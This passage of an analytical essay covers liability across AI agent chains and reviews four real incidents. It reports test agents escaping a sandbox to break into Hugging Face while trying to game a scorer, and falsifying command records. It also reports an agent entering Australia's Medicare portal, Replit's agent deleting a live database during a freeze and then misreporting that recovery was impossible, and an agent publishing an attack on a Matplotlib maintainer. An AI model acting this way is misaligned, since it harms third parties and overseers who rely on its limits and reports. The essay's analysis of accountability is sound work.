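Separate shares match liability to control most closely, because each company pays in proportion to what it did wrong. But if the wholesaler is insolvent, the family loses 20,000 euros. The cap makes no difference under this rule, since the family never agreed to it.

Joint and several liability protects the family from the wholesaler's insolvency. The calculation assumes that the two remaining companies split the wholesaler's 20,000 euros two to one, in proportion to their own fault, though the law on this varies. They pay more than their share, but they chose to do business with the wholesaler and could have looked into its finances, while the baby had no say. The cap affects the final result only if the family collects from the hospital and the cap also covers the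 hospital's claim for the wholesaler's share. If the family collects from the wholesaler, the wholesaler can't use the cap against them.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers and other economic operators jointly and severally liable when they are liable for the same damage, so the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. They cannot limit by contract what they owe that person. In most California cases involving fault, each defendant can owe all of the medical costs but owes only its own share of losses such as pain and distress.

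The contract chain gives the strangest results because the warehouse company pays everything if the wholesaler is solvent and nothing if the wholesaler is insolvent, although the warehouse company's conduct is the same in both cases. The hospital can claim only against the wholesaler, not against the company that shipped the wrong vials. If the wholesaler is insolvent, its administrator might in practice pursue the warehouse company, but any money would be divided among all the wholesaler's creditors.

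Some proposals deliberately base responsibility on more than control. Rens and Haller (2025), in *Who is responsible for agentic AI?*, recommend rules that can make AI service providers liable because they are often best able to pay. That would help if a small clinic had run the chain and couldn't afford 50,000 euros. But the clinic could then have less reason to check its deliveries, unless the provider could recover part of the money when the clinic was careless. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, uses several principles to allocate duties, including control, foreseeability and benefit. Benefit is a good reason to assign duties to a provider that earns money from every order, even if it controls only part of the chain.

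The hospital can address some of these problems before ordering. It can refuse a liability cap that applies to patient injuries, although a small clinic may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. It can also ask the warehouse company for a direct promise of compensation, so that a claim doesn't depend on the wholesaler staying in business. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that whoever accepts a task first deposit money with a third party. A deposit of 50,000 euros for every box of heparin would be excessive, but the hospital can reasonably require proof that both suppliers have insurance for their agents' mistakes.

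## Applying the checks to incidents from 2025 and 2026

The heparin and tubing orders are invented, so nothing about them is hidden. Real incidents are harder to judge because the evidence is incomplete and the companies involved often control it. The same questions apply to each of the four incidents below. What was the chain? Whose reasons should it have followed, and did it? What did the records show? Who understood the system, and who has answered for what happened?

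### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of the platform's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

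The most detailed account of the agents' conduct is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with each other through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Formally, the chain had one hop, from OpenAI's researchers to each agent, but the agents added many more by delegating to one another. One agent acted as an orchestrator, although no person had appointed it. It sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this agent.

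The instructions made clear that the researchers wanted to know whether a model could use the specified flaw. Their more distal reason, which hardly needed stating, was that a test should not harm other companies. The agents followed neither reason. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198, according to OpenAI.

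These agents looked for a way to make a failed task appear solved. They believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and most of them attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Hundreds of agents spent days responding to this supposed check, which METR understands OpenAI wasn't running.

The limits reached the agents, unlike "latex-free" in the tubing order, which was lost along the way. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Tracking failed at the last step, because the agents stated the reason against the attack but didn't act on it.

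A few agents held back. One refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But none alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it. One of them reasoned that there was no user to notify, and some agents reported problems to the message board instead. A rule that agents should stop and ask a human is of little use unless they can reach one.

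### Records that the agents could alter

Investigators rarely get records as full as these. METR received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found no sign that these agents lied but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

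Some of the records were also false. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The examples that METR found were small and obvious tests, aimed at the imagined scorer. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing whether they refer to the same logs. Either way, a log is reliable only if the agents it describes can't reach the software that writes it.

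After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that an order came from the same agent as earlier messages under that name. It gave the order no authority, because no human had authorised the agent to give orders. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

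### Who at OpenAI understood what was happening

METR's investigation doesn't answer this, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its response. The main source is OpenAI itself, which gives this sequence:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
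- On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service that hosted the messages. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its tests on 7 July.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected.
- On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

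In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or what it meant. The staff who had seen the agents communicating were not the ones responsible for deciding whether the tests were safe. The tracing condition is supposed to rule out this split between knowledge and accountability.

The condition does not seem to have been met. The on-call staff in June were arguably in a position to understand the danger, and they could have recommended stopping. But they had seen one alert about one run, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they expected to answer for an attack on another company. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or end a test, which implies that this was not clear enough before.

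Better credentials alone would probably not have stopped the agents. Before restarting the tests, OpenAI removed a credential that many agents shared, but the agents found another way out. They then used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Credentials that work only with a secret key held by the owner would have blocked that route, but the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws and might have found another route.

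Acting on the existing alerts would have helped more. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the June alert shows that a page alone would not have prevented it. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts is more promising, because OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

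### California's suit against OpenAI

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face apologised to its users and said it had reported the break-in to the police and other authorities. OpenAI published its technical report in August and gave METR access without paying for the work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says it stands by its conclusions.

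On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI organisations. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It is suing under laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of 2,500 dollars for each violation.

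*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". By the end of June, OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicate without permission, get onto the internet and set off a security alert. Nobody could have predicted that these 700 agents would choose Hugging Face, but what staff had seen was specific enough to suggest a precaution, and that is the level of foresight needed to trace responsibility to an earlier choice.

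OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That complaint may be fair as a point about enforcement, but a risk that the whole industry recognises is easier to foresee. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

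Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," and said that the people who create and operate them must accept responsibility (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). But the defendants are organisations, so the state could win without anyone establishing which person should have stopped the tests.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

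In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website with data about Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files, and *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that it was carrying out a health research task at the time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

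In this short chain, someone set a research task, an agent pursued it, and the portal's software returned the files. The person who set the task presumably wanted good health statistics, and the non-public files may have contained some. If so, the agent served a proximal reason quite well. But it did not follow the portal's access restrictions, which reflected the government's reasons for keeping some files private. The government had never agreed to deal with the agent, so no contract could have conveyed those reasons. The only standard both sides shared was the ordinary rule against entering other people's systems without permission.

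The biggest difference between this incident and the Hugging Face break-in is how long the victim waited for an explanation. Hugging Face detected its intruders and learned within about a week whose agents they were. The Australian government didn't learn of the June breach until September. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

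OpenAI's logs, whatever they contained, were no use to the government until OpenAI told it about the breach. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised. Their operators lost about three months in which they could have checked. A better log at OpenAI would not have shortened the delay without a duty to notify the people affected and someone assigned to do so.

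OpenAI may not have been responsible for all of the delay. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) draws on emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra. The tracing condition also matters for the organisation that receives a warning, because the notification has to reach someone there who understands it and can act.

It is harder to say whether tracing failed before the breach, because that depends on who set the task, what they knew about the agent's internet access, and who at OpenAI was watching it. Answerability to the people affected clearly failed. Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. A head of government can get an answer that way, but a small clinic whose website an agent had entered probably could not.

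### The database that Replit's agent deleted

The Replit case is much closer to everyday use. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin described the events in public posts as they happened.

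The chain ran from Lemkin to the agent to the database software, all within one company's product. Lemkin's reasons were clearly the ones that counted, because he was the only principal and had stated the freeze instruction plainly. The agent's behaviour did not depend on that instruction when it deleted live data. A single run can't show how often the agent would have ignored a freeze, but a freeze exists to prevent actions like this deletion.

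The agent also falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin then recovered it. Someone who trusted that report might have given up and rebuilt the records by hand. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" deserves no more trust than the report did.

Neither Lemkin nor Replit's engineers had all the relevant information. Lemkin knew why the data mattered but relied on a written instruction to protect it. The engineers knew that the agent could change live data but could not know that he had declared a freeze. They were better placed to prevent the loss because they could restrict the agent for every customer at once.

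Narrower permissions would more clearly have changed the outcome here than in the other incidents. The freeze was only a sentence in a conversation, so the database software could not enforce it. If the agent's credential had given it read-only access to the live data, the database would have blocked the deletion however the agent interpreted its instructions. A better log would have helped Lemkin discover the loss, but it would not have prevented it.

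Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a planning-only mode for the agent. This is a fairly good example of answering for a harm, because Masad had the power to change the product and his response dealt with the actual cause. It was also an easy case, because it involved one provider, one customer and data that turned out to be recoverable.

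### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a free library that many scientists use to draw charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project required a human behind each contribution who could show that they understood it, which is a small tracing condition. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice and gatekeeping.

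Shambaugh could see which account had written the post but not who ran it. Some days later the operator made contact anonymously. Shambaugh reports that the operator described the agent as a social experiment and denied having ordered the attack or read the post before it appeared. The agent had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. It kept running for six days after publishing the post.

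Tracking is harder to judge here than in the Replit case because the operator's standing instructions encouraged the agent to hold strong opinions and not to back down. An agent that answers a rejection with a public attack may be following those instructions closely, even if the operator never imagined this result. But the project had its own rules, and the agent treated the requirement for human understanding as an insult to be answered, so tracking failed by the standard of shared rules.

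The operator could have met the tracing condition, because they had written the instructions, could read what the agent published and could switch it off at any time. Staying anonymous also suggests they had some awareness that others would have good reason to object. But the condition doesn't require that anyone can find the operator, and being able to find them matters just as much to someone in Shambaugh's position.

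If the website had used identity credentials to link each agent's account to a verified person, Shambaugh could have asked the operator for an explanation on the first day, and the operator might have supervised the agent more closely. This requirement would harm honest contributors who have good reasons to use a pseudonym. A website could reduce that harm by verifying operators privately and revealing a name only after a serious complaint.

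Knowing who runs an agent doesn't settle every dispute. Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whose permission Perplexity's shopping agent needs, and adding more detail to a token can't resolve that disagreement.

### The four incidents compared

| Incident | Did the agents follow the right reasons? | Did anyone meet the tracing condition? | Would better tokens or logs have changed the outcome? | Who has answered? |
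|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No; some noted the limits and carried on | Probably not; different staff held different parts of the picture | Safer tokens might have closed one route; pausing the tests after an alert would have done more | OpenAI, in a public report; California's suit continues |
| Medicare portal | No, by the portal's rules on access | Unclear | Logs alone would not; prompt notice would have let officials check other systems sooner | OpenAI, after about three months |
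| Replit | No; the freeze did not stop the deletion | Probably not; customer and provider each knew part | Yes; a read-only credential would have blocked the deletion | Replit's chief executive, within days |
| Matplotlib | No, by the project's rules; perhaps yes, by the operator's | The operator could have | A verified identity would have revealed the operator, but not necessarily stopped the post | The operator, anonymously |

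Tracking failed in all four incidents, but for different reasons. In the Replit case, nothing enforced a clear instruction. At Hugging Face, the agents overrode limits they had written down themselves. In the Matplotlib case, the operator's instructions conflicted with the project's rules. A hospital that learned only from Replit would restrict its agents' credentials, which is worthwhile, but it still could not find out who was running a supplier's agent.

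### How far these cases support general conclusions

None of the four incidents closely resembles the heparin order, because none involves agents from several companies passing work along in sequence with permission. The Hugging Face agents delegated to each other, but they all belonged to OpenAI and had no permission to cooperate. The other three incidents involved one agent each. The four incidents therefore can't show how well responsibility can be traced through a chain of cooperating companies, and the best evidence on that still comes from experiments.

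Some kinds of failure are also more likely to be publicized. A break-in or a deleted database makes the news, but an order from a purchasing agent that dropped the words "latex-free" looks like any other. The hospital might discover the mistake when a patient reacted to the tubing, and it would have little reason to tell a newspaper. Agents probably drop requirements unnoticed much more often than these four cases suggest.

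Companies also know of more incidents than the public does. According to Xinhua, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing but had disclosed only 27. If that is right, outsiders could study at most about a third of them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Half of the incidents described here involve OpenAI, but its agents aren't necessarily worse than other companies', since OpenAI has also published unusually detailed evidence about its own failures.

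Even for one well-documented incident, the failure rate depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, which mostly worked alone, and about 700 of them (less than 4%) attacked Hugging Face. But of the 533 agents that had already been active on the message board for several hours when the attack began, reading each other's messages, more than 90% joined in. Neither rate can be used to predict what a hospital's purchasing agents would do with ordinary tasks and the usual safeguards switched on.

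A single case can still refute a general claim. These cases show that a clear instruction isn't always enough to protect a live database, and that agents don't always report other agents' wrongdoing to a human. They can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody counts the chains that worked. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. The hospital could do the same on a small scale by recording every order in which an agent dropped or changed a requirement, including those staff caught in time, along with the total number of orders.
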